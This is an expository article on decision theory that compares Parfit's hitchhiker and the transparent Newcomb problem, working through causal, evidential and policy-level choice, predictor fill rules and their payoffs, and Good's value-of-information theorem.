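# Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker as tests of policy-level choice

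## The two problems and the theories they test

Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of which choice is rational for someone with given beliefs and desires. In each, a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and grants or withholds a large benefit based on that forecast. The agent learns what the predictor did before choosing. In the hitchhiker problem, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is safe. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if she predicts that the agent, after seeing the million, will leave behind another thousand dollars.

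By the time the agent has to pay the driver or leave the thousand, he already has the large benefit and cannot lose it, so giving up the money looks like waste. But being someone who would refuse to give it up makes him unlikely to have received the benefit in the first place.

### The hitchhiker

The original story comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a great reward to take him home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they arrive. Parfit supposes that he is "transparent, unable to deceive others", because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He also supposes that he is "never self-denying", so he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Handing over the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows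 that he would break the promise. The stranger can tell, and he spends the night in the desert. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep promises even when doing so would be worse for him, she would have driven him home.

Parfit's target is the Self-interest Theory, or S, which gives each person one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aims it gives him makes him achieve them less well on the whole. Incompetence can produce this result, as when a thief steals whenever he expects to escape but often gets caught. Parfit blames the thief for that and sets such cases aside. He is interested in people who apply S without error and still do worse because of the kind of people they are.

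Parfit's first example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But she would do that only if she cared much less about the books, and then the work would bore her, which would be even worse. Someone who thinks a good life consists in fulfilled desires rather than happiness can deny that Kate's overwork is bad for her, so Parfit adds the desert case, which does not depend on hedonism.

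Parfit considers the reply that a self-interested traveller could simply decide to keep the promise, since deciding to keep it would get him home. Parfit answers that the traveller knows he is never self-denying, so he knows he will not pay once he is home, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller can decide to pay, he must believe that he will no longer be never self-denying. Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true, so the traveller needs an actual change of character to get out of the desert.

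Parfit thinks none of this makes S fail in its own terms. According to S, being never self-denying is the supremely rational disposition, but the aim S gives each person is for his life to go well, not to have that disposition. If a traveller would do better by becoming trustworthy, S implies that he ought to become trustworthy if he can. If he could change and does not, the bad result comes from ignoring S. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after refusing his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate. But S also implies that it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself. So it can be rational to acquire the disposition to pay and yet irrational to pay, which the philosopher David Gauthier later disputed.

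The story depends on several stipulations that Parfit left unspoken and that Greene (2013) spells out in *Rationality and Success*. The traveller must care only about getting home and keeping his money, and attach no value to promises or to rewarding those who help him. He must have no means of precommitment, such as a drug or external device that would bind him to pay. The driver must be unable to impose a penalty on him at least as large as the reward. Without these conditions, he might have an ordinary reason to pay or an ordinary way to guarantee payment, and there would be no puzzle.

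In later retellings the stakes are higher. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an encyclopedia entry on an AI research discussion site, quotes a version in which the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, and he wants $100 from a cash machine when they reach town. Both men are perfectly selfish. The traveller says yes, but Ekman can tell from his face that he is lying and drives off.

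This discussion takes its numbers from the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride into the city if the agent will visit a cash machine on arrival and give her $1,000. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. The dollar figures stand for utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, so the agent counts death as a thousand times worse than losing the fare. Parfit asked whether a theory of rationality condemns itself when it is bad for people to have the disposition that the theory ranks highest. Yudkowsky and Soares instead ask about a single act, whether the agent should go to the machine and pay once he has reached the city.

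The problem in Parfit's hitchhiker also arises outside the desert. Gauthier adapted David Hume's example of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Each needs the other's help, but whoever gets help first has nothing to gain by returning it. John Broome (2001) imagined a shepherd who meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch one scrawny sheep, while half the flock dies of fright or goes over a cliff. Both would do better if the wolf let the flock through and then received the juiciest lamb, but once the flock is safe on the plain, the shepherd has no reason to hand over the lamb. Greene assigns the same values in both stories, $1,000 to the favour owed and $1,000,000 to the benefit received, and finds that the choice is the same as the hitchhiker's.

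### Newcomb's problem, with the box closed and open

The second puzzle is a variant of one that William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in a 1969 essay. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit that essay with introducing the problem to philosophers. An agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both box A and box B ("two-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has forecast such choices correctly 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

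| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the right answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, where 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

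Newcomb's problem can be posed without boxes. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version by James Joyce in which a rich psychologist stops someone on the way to the bank on a Monday and offers them a thousand-dollar bill. He explains that on Friday he predicted how they would respond, and deposited a million dollars in their account if he expected them to refuse. Joyce's version makes clear that refusing the bill on Monday will not change the account balance, since the deposit was either made or not made on Friday.

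In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put $1 million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. This condition is the fill rule, and other versions of the problem use different ones. When the agent sees that both boxes are full, should he leave the $1,000 behind?

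Almost thirty years before Drescher's book, Gibbard and Harper (1978) described a similar problem in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a founding essay of causal decision theory. The subject takes the contents of the opaque box first, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. The box is still opaque, but the subject makes this decision knowing what Drescher's agent knows. Gibbard and Harper were responding to the one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers, "why ain'cha rich?" According to Greene, they introduced the variant to show that the taunt also applies to followers of evidential decision theory, who end up poor there too. He calls such cases "open" Newcomb problems. Joyce's version becomes one if the passer-by checks the bank balance on a phone before answering the psychologist.

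The word "transparent" has two senses here, as Greene warns in the later paper. Parfit, Gauthier and Broome use it of an agent whom other people can see through well enough to foresee what he will do, while in the transparent Newcomb problem the boxes are transparent. Both puzzles need an agent whom others can predict, and in both the agent learns what was predicted. The traveller learns it by arriving in the city, and the player by looking into the box.

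### Acts, observations and policies

An act is what the agent does at the moment of choice, such as paying the driver or taking both boxes. An observation is what he learns beforehand. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation he might make. In the transparent Newcomb problem he may see a full box or an empty one, and may take one box or two in either event, which makes four policies:

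- take one box whatever he sees;
- take both boxes whatever he sees;
- take one box if box B is full and both if it is empty;
- take both boxes if box B is full and one if it is empty.

The hitchhiker has only two policies, paying on arrival or not paying, because he gets to choose only if he reaches the city. The original Newcomb problem also has only two, because the agent learns nothing about box B before choosing, so a policy there amounts to an act.

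An agent who chooses acts picks the best act given everything he has observed so far, while an agent who chooses policies picks the plan that is best as judged before the observation and then carries it out. The difference matters because the predictor has to move before the agent acts. She can respond only to a forecast of his policy, that is, of what he would do if he made a certain observation.

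Standard theories of choice rank options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In a small example from Parfit, an act has a nine in ten chance of bringing a benefit B and a one in ten chance of causing a loss of 2B. Its expected benefit is 9/10 × B − 1/10 × 2B, or seven-tenths of B. If B is $1,000, the expected benefit is $700.

An agent updates on an observation by eliminating the possibilities it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose an agent thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty. If he looks and sees the money, his probability that the box is full rises from one half to one, or nearly one, since he could be misperceiving. In the usual notation, P(o) is the probability of an outcome o, and P(o | x) is its probability after updating on the observation x.

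### Two ways to compute expected utility

Under both evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), the agent updates on what he has observed and then maximizes expected utility. The theories differ in which probability they use to weight each outcome.

Under EDT the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given what he already knows. He treats the act as one more piece of evidence and asks how probable each outcome is on the assumption that he performs it. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as conditioning on the observation x and the act a together:

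EDT value of a = Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and Σ means the agent adds up the terms for all possible outcomes.

Under CDT the agent chooses the act whose effects are best in expectation. Gibbard and Harper captured this with counterfactual conditionals, sentences of the form "if I were to do a, then o would result". As Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, explains, the idea is that such sentences track what an act would bring about. With the symbol □→ for the conditional, and the observation x written in to match the formula above:

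CDT value of a = Σ P(a □→ o | x) × U(o)

Other causal theorists do without counterfactuals of this sort, but the guiding idea is common to them.

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the two quantities can differ. A rational person may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. An observer who learned that she took the $1 would suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. So the probability that she ends up rich, given that she takes the $1, could be quite high. But if there is actually no such man, taking the $1 would leave her $99 worse off than taking the $100.

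In Newcomb's original problem the two formulas give opposite answers. Take the predictor's 99% to hold for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. For an agent who follows EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full, and taking both is strong evidence that it is empty:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

He takes one box. The predictor does not even have to be very good. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value as soon as her accuracy exceeds 50.05%, a shade better than a coin toss. (Some refinements of EDT do lead the agent to take both boxes, among them one that uses Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure. The standard version does not.)

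An agent who follows CDT starts from the fact that his choice has no influence on what is in the box. Let p be his probability that box B is full. It is the same p whichever act he considers, because neither act would put money in or take it out:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. This is a dominance argument, because taking both pays more in each column of the table above.

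Evidential theorists accept what the table shows but object to how it is used. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general rule that the states heading the columns of a decision table must be independent of the acts. Greene points out that the two camps understand independence differently. Causal theorists require only that the act not affect the state, and the agent's choice does not affect a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. Evidential theorists require that the act carry no information about the state, but in Newcomb's problem it carries a great deal.

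### Where the rivals agree

Once the agent can see into box B, CDT and EDT no longer disagree. The follower of CDT takes both boxes for the same reason as before. The follower of EDT now takes both as well, because he has updated on seeing the million, and leaving the thousand behind would give him no further evidence about what is in the box. He would only go home with $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000. The traveller in the city also keeps his $1,000 on either theory, since paying the driver cannot cause a rescue that has already happened or be evidence for a rescue he already knows about.

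A competent predictor who knows that an agent follows CDT or EDT expects him to take both boxes on seeing them full, so she leaves box B empty. When the driver asks such an agent whether he will pay, he either admits that he won't or lies, and she catches 99 lies in 100. Agents who follow either theory therefore nearly always find box B empty or are left behind by the driver, while people who would have given up the thousand usually collect the million or survive.

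That is awkward for EDT in particular. Its defenders have long argued against CDT on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer, but EDT does no better than CDT on these two problems. Causal and evidential probabilities lead to the same choices here, so the difference between them can't be the source of the trouble. Both theories rank acts after updating on everything the agent has seen. Some decision theorists have given up that practice, and under their theories, including functional decision theory, the traveller pays and the player leaves the visible thousand.

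## What exactly is predicted, and whether the two problems are the same

The fill rule "box B is full if and only if the agent one-boxes" works in Newcomb's original problem, where a policy amounts to a single act. In the transparent version, the agent sees into the box before choosing, so he can do one thing on finding a million and another on finding nothing. Whatever the predictor does, the rule is false if he would two-box on seeing the million and one-box on seeing nothing, and true if he would do the opposite.

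Some published versions of the transparent problem don't fully specify what the predictor predicts. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) imagines a predictor who rewards people for choosing only one box "even after they have seen the contents of the boxes". This covers people who one-box whatever they see, but it doesn't specify how the predictor treats people whose choice depends on what they see.

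### Four policies and two forecasts

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the agent's four possible policies. A one-boxer always takes one box, and a two-boxer always takes both, whatever they see. A conformist takes one box if box B is full and both if it is empty. A rebel, or contrary agent, does the reverse.

The loose rule works for agents who ignore what they see. The predictor fills the box for the one-boxer and leaves it empty for the two-boxer, and she is right in both cases.

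The predictor can't be right about the contrary agent, even if she knows everything about how his mind works, because he sees her forecast before he acts and always does the opposite. If she expects him to one-box and fills the box, he sees the million and takes both boxes. If she expects him to two-box and leaves the box empty, he sees that and takes only that box.

The predictor can't be wrong about the conformist. If she fills the box, he takes only that box, and if she leaves it empty, he takes both. The rule therefore gives her no reason to prefer either option, although he gets $1,000,000 if she fills it and $1,000 if she doesn't.

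Making the predictor fallible doesn't help. Suppose the rule is only that the box is full in 99% of the cases where an agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of the cases where he two-boxes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that the contrary agent falsifies this rule too. He one-boxes only when the box is empty and two-boxes only when it is full, so both percentages are zero for him.

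### Two repairs

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, keeps the loose rule but bars agents whose dispositions would make correct prediction impossible, such as the contrary agent. He assumes that the predictor leaves the box empty for the conformist, so only an agent who would one-box whatever he saw gets the million.

The ban doesn't undermine Meacham's comparison, though it looks ad hoc, because the agents he compares (followers of CDT, followers of EDT and agents who always one-box) all satisfy his condition. He needs a similar ban in a betting case from Arntzenius, where a predictor tells a gambler before each baseball game whether he will win his bet. The gambler could decide to back the Red Sox whenever the predictor says he will win and the Yankees whenever the predictor says he will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, either announcement would then be false.

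The alternative is to let anyone play and change what the predictor forecasts, as Gary Drescher, Yudkowsky and Soares, and MacDermott and colleagues do in their versions. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box "when faced with a visibly full Box B". The contrary agent then poses no special difficulty. He would two-box on seeing the million, so she leaves the box empty. He one-boxes and gets nothing, but this does not prove her wrong, because she only predicted what he would do if the box were full. The conformist would one-box on seeing the million, so he gets it.

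This rule requires the predictor to know what an agent would do in a situation he may never be in. A commenter on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* describes one way she could find out, at least if the agent is a computer program. She can simulate him seeing a full box and check what the simulation does. This works even for an agent who would take both boxes and so will probably never see a real full one.

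It also affects what counts as her record of success. When the box is empty, nobody sees whether she was right about what the agent would have done with a full one. On Arbital's account, her record is only that everyone who has seen a full box has one-boxed. Some people who found the box empty indignantly insisted that they would have left the thousand, but given how well she does in the cases that can be checked, they were probably wrong.

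Such a record depends on the mix of people she predicts as well as on her accuracy. Suppose she is right 99% of the time both about people who would leave the thousand and about people who would take it. If the two groups are equally large, 99% of those who see a full box will leave the thousand. But if only one person in a hundred would leave it, half of those who see a full box will take it. Below, 99% accuracy means that she is right 99% of the time about agents with any given policy.

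Arbital also prefers a predictor who might be wrong. If she were infallible, an agent who saw a full box and considered taking both would be considering something impossible, which would raise the separate problem of how to reason from impossible assumptions.

### Predicting the rule and not the decision

To explain why the second repair works, MacDermott and colleagues distinguish an agent's decision from his decision rule. His decision is what he does, such as taking both boxes. In a problem with only one decision, his decision rule is the same as his policy. They propose as a general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the decision rule and never on the decision.

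Decision problems can be drawn as graphs, with an arrow from one variable to another when the second depends on the first. In the transparent problem there must be an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent looks into the box before he chooses. If the prediction also depended on the decision, a second arrow would run back and form a loop. One would need to know whether the box is full to work out what the agent does, and what the agent does to work out whether the box is full. There may be no consistent answer, as with the contrary agent, or two, as with the conformist.

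If the prediction depends on the decision rule instead, the loop disappears. The rule exists before the predictor makes her forecast, the forecast determines what is in the box, and the rule and the contents together determine the act. Any probabilities for the forecast given the rule are then consistent with any probabilities for the act given the forecast. A forecast of what the agent would do on seeing a full box satisfies the principle because it is about one part of his decision rule.

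The loose rule is harmless in the original Newcomb problem because the agent can't see what is in the opaque box before choosing, so the prediction doesn't affect the decision and there is no loop.

A decision rule can also depend on things other than the box. Arbital gives an example that it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. An agent has until the end of the day to choose, and he resolves that if he sees a full box, he will one-box if and only if the S&P 500 rises that day. The predictor cannot forecast his act without forecasting the market. If the agent finds the box full, he has good evidence that shares will rise, and he can buy options that pay off if they do. The example depends on a predictor who can foresee anything that might influence the agent's choice, which is a much greater power than being a good judge of people.

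### What each policy earns

The predictor could just as well predict what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. The table gives the payoffs under both fill rules for a perfect predictor, and the average payoffs for one who is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Filled if he one-boxes on seeing full: perfect predictor | Same rule, 99% accuracy | Filled if he one-boxes on seeing empty: perfect predictor | Same rule, 99% accuracy |
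|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Conformist: one-box on full, two-box on empty | $1,000,000 | $990,010 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Contrary: two-box on full, one-box on empty | $0 | $10,010 | $1,001,000 | $990,990 |

Under the rule about full boxes, the conformist's expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues give the same figure for an agent who has bound himself to one-box if the million is there and is free to take the thousand if it is not. He averages $10 more than an agent who always one-boxes, because he takes the $1,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty.

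Under the rule about empty boxes, the contrary agent, whom Meacham had to exclude, now does best. The predictor foresees that he would leave the thousand if he saw the other box empty, so she fills that box, and he then takes both. The conformist now does no better than the two-boxer. Even an agent who chooses whole policies takes both boxes on seeing the million. He gets the million because he would leave the $1,000 if the other box were empty, and critics of policy-level choice object separately to that willingness.

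So whether a policy-level chooser should leave the visible thousand depends on which part of his policy the predictor responds to, and not just on the boxes being transparent. There are four policies but only two states of box B, so she can't use the box to tell the agent exactly which policy she expects. The Effective Altruism Forum post considers several ways she might proceed. If she simulates the agent only with a full box, she can't tell a conformist from a one-boxer, or a contrary agent from a two-boxer. If she simulates him only with an empty box, she can't tell a contrary agent from a one-boxer, or a conformist from a two-boxer. If she simulates both, she can identify all four policies, but she still needs a rule for what to show conformists and contrary agents. The post suggests that she might show them two empty boxes.

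### Paying the driver and leaving the thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares use the rule about full boxes, and they say that one-boxing under it is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Arbital adds that no decision theory, so far as its authors know, disputes the similarity. The parts correspond as follows:

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|
| The driver | The predictor |
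| A ride to the city, worth $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 in box B |
| Arriving in the city | Seeing that both boxes are full |
| Paying the driver $1,000 | Leaving the $1,000 in box A |
| Dying in the desert | Finding box B empty |

The payoffs also correspond. Suppose arriving and keeping the money is worth $0, arriving and paying −$1,000, and dying −$1,000,000. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which option is best, so we can add $1,001,000 to each, making them worth $1,001,000, $1,000,000 and $1,000. These are the Transparent Newcomb payoffs for taking both boxes when box B is full, taking only box B when it is full, and taking both when it is empty. If the driver predicts with 99% accuracy whether the traveller will pay, a traveller who would pay can expect $990,010 on this scale, like the conformist, and one who would not pay can expect $11,000, like the two-boxer.

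Whether the two problems correspond depends on the rule for filling the box. A traveller whom the driver leaves in the desert has no further choice to make, so he faces nothing like the choice in front of an empty box. There can therefore be no contrary traveller, who would pay only if left behind, and the loose rule "she rescues him if and only if he pays" causes no paradox as long as a traveller she leaves behind cannot pay. If the box were filled according to what the agent would do on seeing it empty, the comparison would not hold at all, because the driver would have to rescue people based on what they would do if she abandoned them.

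According to the Alignment Forum entry, a driver who is fairly good at reading faces would be enough, if the traveller values the improvement in his chance of survival at more than $1,000. With the figures above, a traveller who would pay does better on average than one who wouldn't once the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

### Reading an intention and forecasting an act

This argument has a gap, because Yudkowsky and Soares's paper first describes the driver as detecting lies. It describes her as predicting whether the agent will pay only when it compares the two problems. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false when he makes it, so a traveller could sincerely intend to pay, pass her test, and change his mind at the cash machine. He would get the ride and keep his $1,000, and she would have been right that he wasn't lying.

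Yudkowsky and Soares assume that followers of CDT and EDT are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival, so they can't honestly say that they would pay. If a traveller knows himself this well, detecting whether he is lying is equivalent to predicting whether he will pay. Parfit's own traveller fits this assumption, since he knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him.

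In the Alignment Forum entry, the driver takes a more active part in the prediction. The traveller knows whether he will pay, and he can't keep this knowledge from showing on his face. She may also ask him whether he has really thought through what he will do, and whether he is trying to think one thing now while knowing that he will probably think another in the city. Her questions would catch someone who half-knows he is deceiving himself, but not someone who sincerely and confidently expects to pay but won't. If there are many such travellers, a traveller in the desert does best to have a sincere intention to pay that will not last. This has no equivalent in a transparent Newcomb problem where the predictor forecasts the act.

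The driver also decides while the traveller is in front of her. His state of mind at that moment affects what she does, so even by the standards of CDT he should change it if he could. A Newcomb predictor may have made her forecast long before. Meacham considers one who makes it before the agent is born, when a follower of CDT has no opportunity to influence the predictor. This difference between the problems affects only what the agent can do before he reaches the cash machine or sees two full boxes.

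### Why someone might pay and still take both boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares report that many people think the traveller should pay, while the most common view of the transparent Newcomb problem is that the agent should take both boxes. Arntzenius calls people who leave the visible money "insane". If the two choices are equivalent, one of these judgements seems to be mistaken.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two explanations for why people's intuitions about the two problems differ. The first is that the money on the table stands out in transparent Newcomb, while a death in the desert stands out in Parfit's hitchhiker. The second is that the hitchhiker's story has "*moral* overtones", because a traveller who keeps the money betrays someone who saved his life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing do not deserve much trust.

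The moral explanation may be more than a matter of framing. The traveller has promised the driver $1,000, and she goes without it if he breaks his word after she has done her part. The agent in front of the boxes has promised nothing, and in the usual version nobody is worse off if he takes the $1,000. The stipulations Greene spells out remove these considerations by making the traveller indifferent to promises and to rewarding people who help him. The Alignment Forum entry does the same in a footnote, which grants that the reader would keep the promise out of honesty but limits the question to a perfectly selfish agent. But sympathy for the driver can still affect the judgement of a reader who accepts such a stipulation.

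Suppose a traveller would rather lose $1,000 than break his promise. Then he should pay according to both CDT and EDT. He can consistently take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb, because no promise is at stake there. The two problems have different utilities for him, and the claim that they are equivalent applies only when the utilities are the same.

This defends the people who pay and two-box, but it also weakens the hitchhiker as evidence for policy-level choice. Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT's and EDT's advice in the city contradicts many people's intuitions. If those people are thinking of the promise, their intuition is about honesty and doesn't support leaving a thousand dollars in a box. One could test what people are responding to by changing the stories. The predictor might ask the agent for his word and put up the million from her own savings, or a machine might rescue the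 traveller and then shred his $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their two explanations as conjectures and cite no such test.

The two problems also differ in the predictor's motive. According to the Alignment Forum entry, the driver has an understandable reason to act, since she wants to be paid, whereas the Newcomb predictor hands out a million dollars for no apparent purpose. The driver's motive makes the hitchhiker's predicament more believable and may make his paying seem less eccentric, but it does not change what he gains or loses by paying once he is in the city. If he cares only about getting home and keeping his money, and the driver predicts the act itself, the usual argument for taking both boxes is equally an argument for refusing to pay.

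## Why causal and evidential theories both keep the money

### In front of the full box

Suppose an agent has looked into both boxes and seen the million in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate what each act is worth to him and get the same figures for both theories:

| | Value under CDT | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

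CDT's argument from Newcomb's original problem still applies. Seeing the money makes the agent certain that box B is full, but taking both boxes still gets him $1,000 more than taking only box B, because nothing he does now affects whether the million is there.

Under EDT, the observation reverses the answer. Before the agent looks, box B is 99% likely to be full if he one-boxes and 1% likely if he two-boxes. After he looks, both probabilities are one:

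P(full | sees full, takes one box) = P(full | sees full, takes both boxes) = 1

Only the $1,000 now separates the two acts. His choice is still evidence about something, since by taking both boxes he learns that the predictor made one of her rare mistakes. But her mistake was in his favour, so this news costs him nothing. (The evidential figures assume that he gives each act some probability. EDT cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain he won't perform.)

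MacDermott and colleagues use a causal graph to show how each theory reaches its answer. The agent's decision rule influences both his decision and the predictor's forecast, and the forecast determines what is in the box. His decision can therefore carry information about the box along a path that runs back to the rule and then forward through the forecast. CDT treats the decision as if someone had set it from outside, which cuts the link between the decision and the rule. EDT keeps that link, and in the original problem the whole case for one-boxing depends on it. In the transparent problem, the agent has already observed the forecast, which lies on the path between his decision and the box, so his decision gives him no further evidence about the money.

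EDT and CDT can disagree again if the agent might mistake an empty box for a full one, perhaps because of a hallucination. The predictor rarely fills the box for someone who would take both boxes on seeming to see a million, so for an evidential agent, taking both is evidence that the million isn't really there. With a 99% accurate predictor, this evidence outweighs the extra $1,000 once the chance of an empty box looking full exceeds about 1 in 100,000. EDT then recommends one-boxing, while CDT still recommends taking both. The standard verdict that EDT recommends taking both therefore relies on the stipulation that the agent's eyesight is almost infallible.

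### In the city and in the desert

Under both theories, once the rescued hitchhiker is in the city, paying the driver is worth $1,000 less than keeping the money, because paying can neither cause the ride nor give him any more evidence about it.

In the desert, the hitchhiker would have ranked paying above keeping the money, because travellers who will pay do far better on average than those who won't. He would gladly promise to pay.

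But he can work through the calculation he will make in the city while still in the desert, so, like Parfit's traveller, he knows that he will keep the money and can't sincerely promise to pay. His wish to be rescued gives him a reason to say he will pay but no reason to do it, because he will already have been rescued when the payment is due.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) build this kind of foresight into formal versions of CDT and EDT for agents who make several decisions in a row. They work backwards from the last decision and accept a plan only if it is time consistent, meaning that at every later point the agent would still rank the plan's next step highest. A plan to promise, ride and then pay fails this test because at the cash machine the traveller would rank keeping the money above paying. He is left with the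 plan to ride if the driver will take him and then keep the money.

### Paying not to look

An evidential agent who has not yet looked into box B prefers to take it alone, but he knows that once he looks he will want both boxes, whatever he sees. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he would therefore pay for a blindfold to avoid looking. They count this against EDT, on the premise that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make him worse off.

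That premise has a proof behind it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. As Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, state the result, a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing. It rests on several assumptions:

- The observation costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- Making it does not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends.
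- It tells the agent exactly which one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities is true.
- The agent updates his probabilities on what he learns and then maximizes expected utility.

Their example is a $1 bet on a horse. Suppose the horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average, and a tipster is right 80% of the time. An agent who bets only when the tipster forecasts a win will bet half the time and gain an average of $0.60 per bet, so the free tip is worth $0.30 to him. In general, an uninformed agent has to pick the same act whatever the answer is, while an informed agent can pick the best act for each answer. The informed agent should do at least as well, since he could still pick the same act every time.

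Everitt and colleagues work out what happens when an agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box first. They set the initial probability that it is full at one half, and they consider two versions of EDT. In the first, the agent treats only his next act as evidence. In the second, he treats everything he plans to do as evidence. With a predictor who is wrong 1% of the time, the main plans have these values:

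| Plan | EDT, next act as evidence | EDT, whole plan as evidence | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box regardless | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, take both regardless | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The second version of EDT assigns the same value to looking and then one-boxing as to one-boxing without looking. But the plan to look and then one-box is not time consistent, because an agent who sees what is inside will want both boxes and end up with the plan in the last row. An agent who follows the first version would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and one who follows the second would pay up to $979,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes either way and doesn't care whether he looks. Everitt and colleagues hold that the winning response is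 to be indifferent to looking and then to one-box, so each theory gets half of this right.

The blindfold is worth buying only if the predictor foresees that the agent will wear it and predicts the choice he will make without seeing. Under the fill rule based on what he would do if he saw a full box, she leaves box B empty for an evidential agent whether or not he covers his eyes. The post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* stipulates the necessary foresight in a case it calls Newcomb Revelation, where the predictor knew that the agent would have the chance to look and allowed for his response.

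### What the reluctance to look proves

Arntzenius also objects to EDT on these grounds, but he draws a different lesson. Suppose a friend shares an agent's beliefs and desires, has seen what is in the boxes, and can only advise him what to do. Arntzenius argues that the agent should follow her advice, and should trust his own better-informed future self in the same way. An evidential agent facing a closed box can't do this, since he knows that the friend will recommend both boxes whatever she has seen. A follower of CDT has no such conflict, because he wanted both boxes all along. So the same defect in EDT can be used to argue for two-boxing in both problems or, as Yudkowsky and Soares would have it, one-boxing in both. The value-of-information argument shows that an evidential agent's choices before and after looking conflict, but not which of them he should change.

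A defender of EDT can reply that information can harm someone whom others predict. In Newcomb Revelation, looking does not change what is in box B, but it is strong evidence that the box is empty, because the predictor expects people who look to take both boxes. Good's proof requires each possible finding to be equally likely whether or not the agent looks. Under EDT that condition fails here, since box B is probably full if the agent one-boxes without looking and probably empty if he looks. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows that the original formula can then greatly overvalue looking. An agent who is sure that he will refuse to look and will one-box is nearly sure that box B is full, so the formula values looking at almost $1,001,000, although people who look usually find box B empty.

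The post also describes cases in which a follower of CDT should refuse free information. In one, a psychologist works out which of two boxes an agent would take without evidence about their contents, and puts $1 in that box. Someone else then offers the agent a note that has a 90% chance of naming the right box. The agent can expect the full dollar if he leaves the note unread, but only $0.90 if he reads it, because he will then take the box it names. Reluctance to learn is therefore not a flaw specific to evidential agents.

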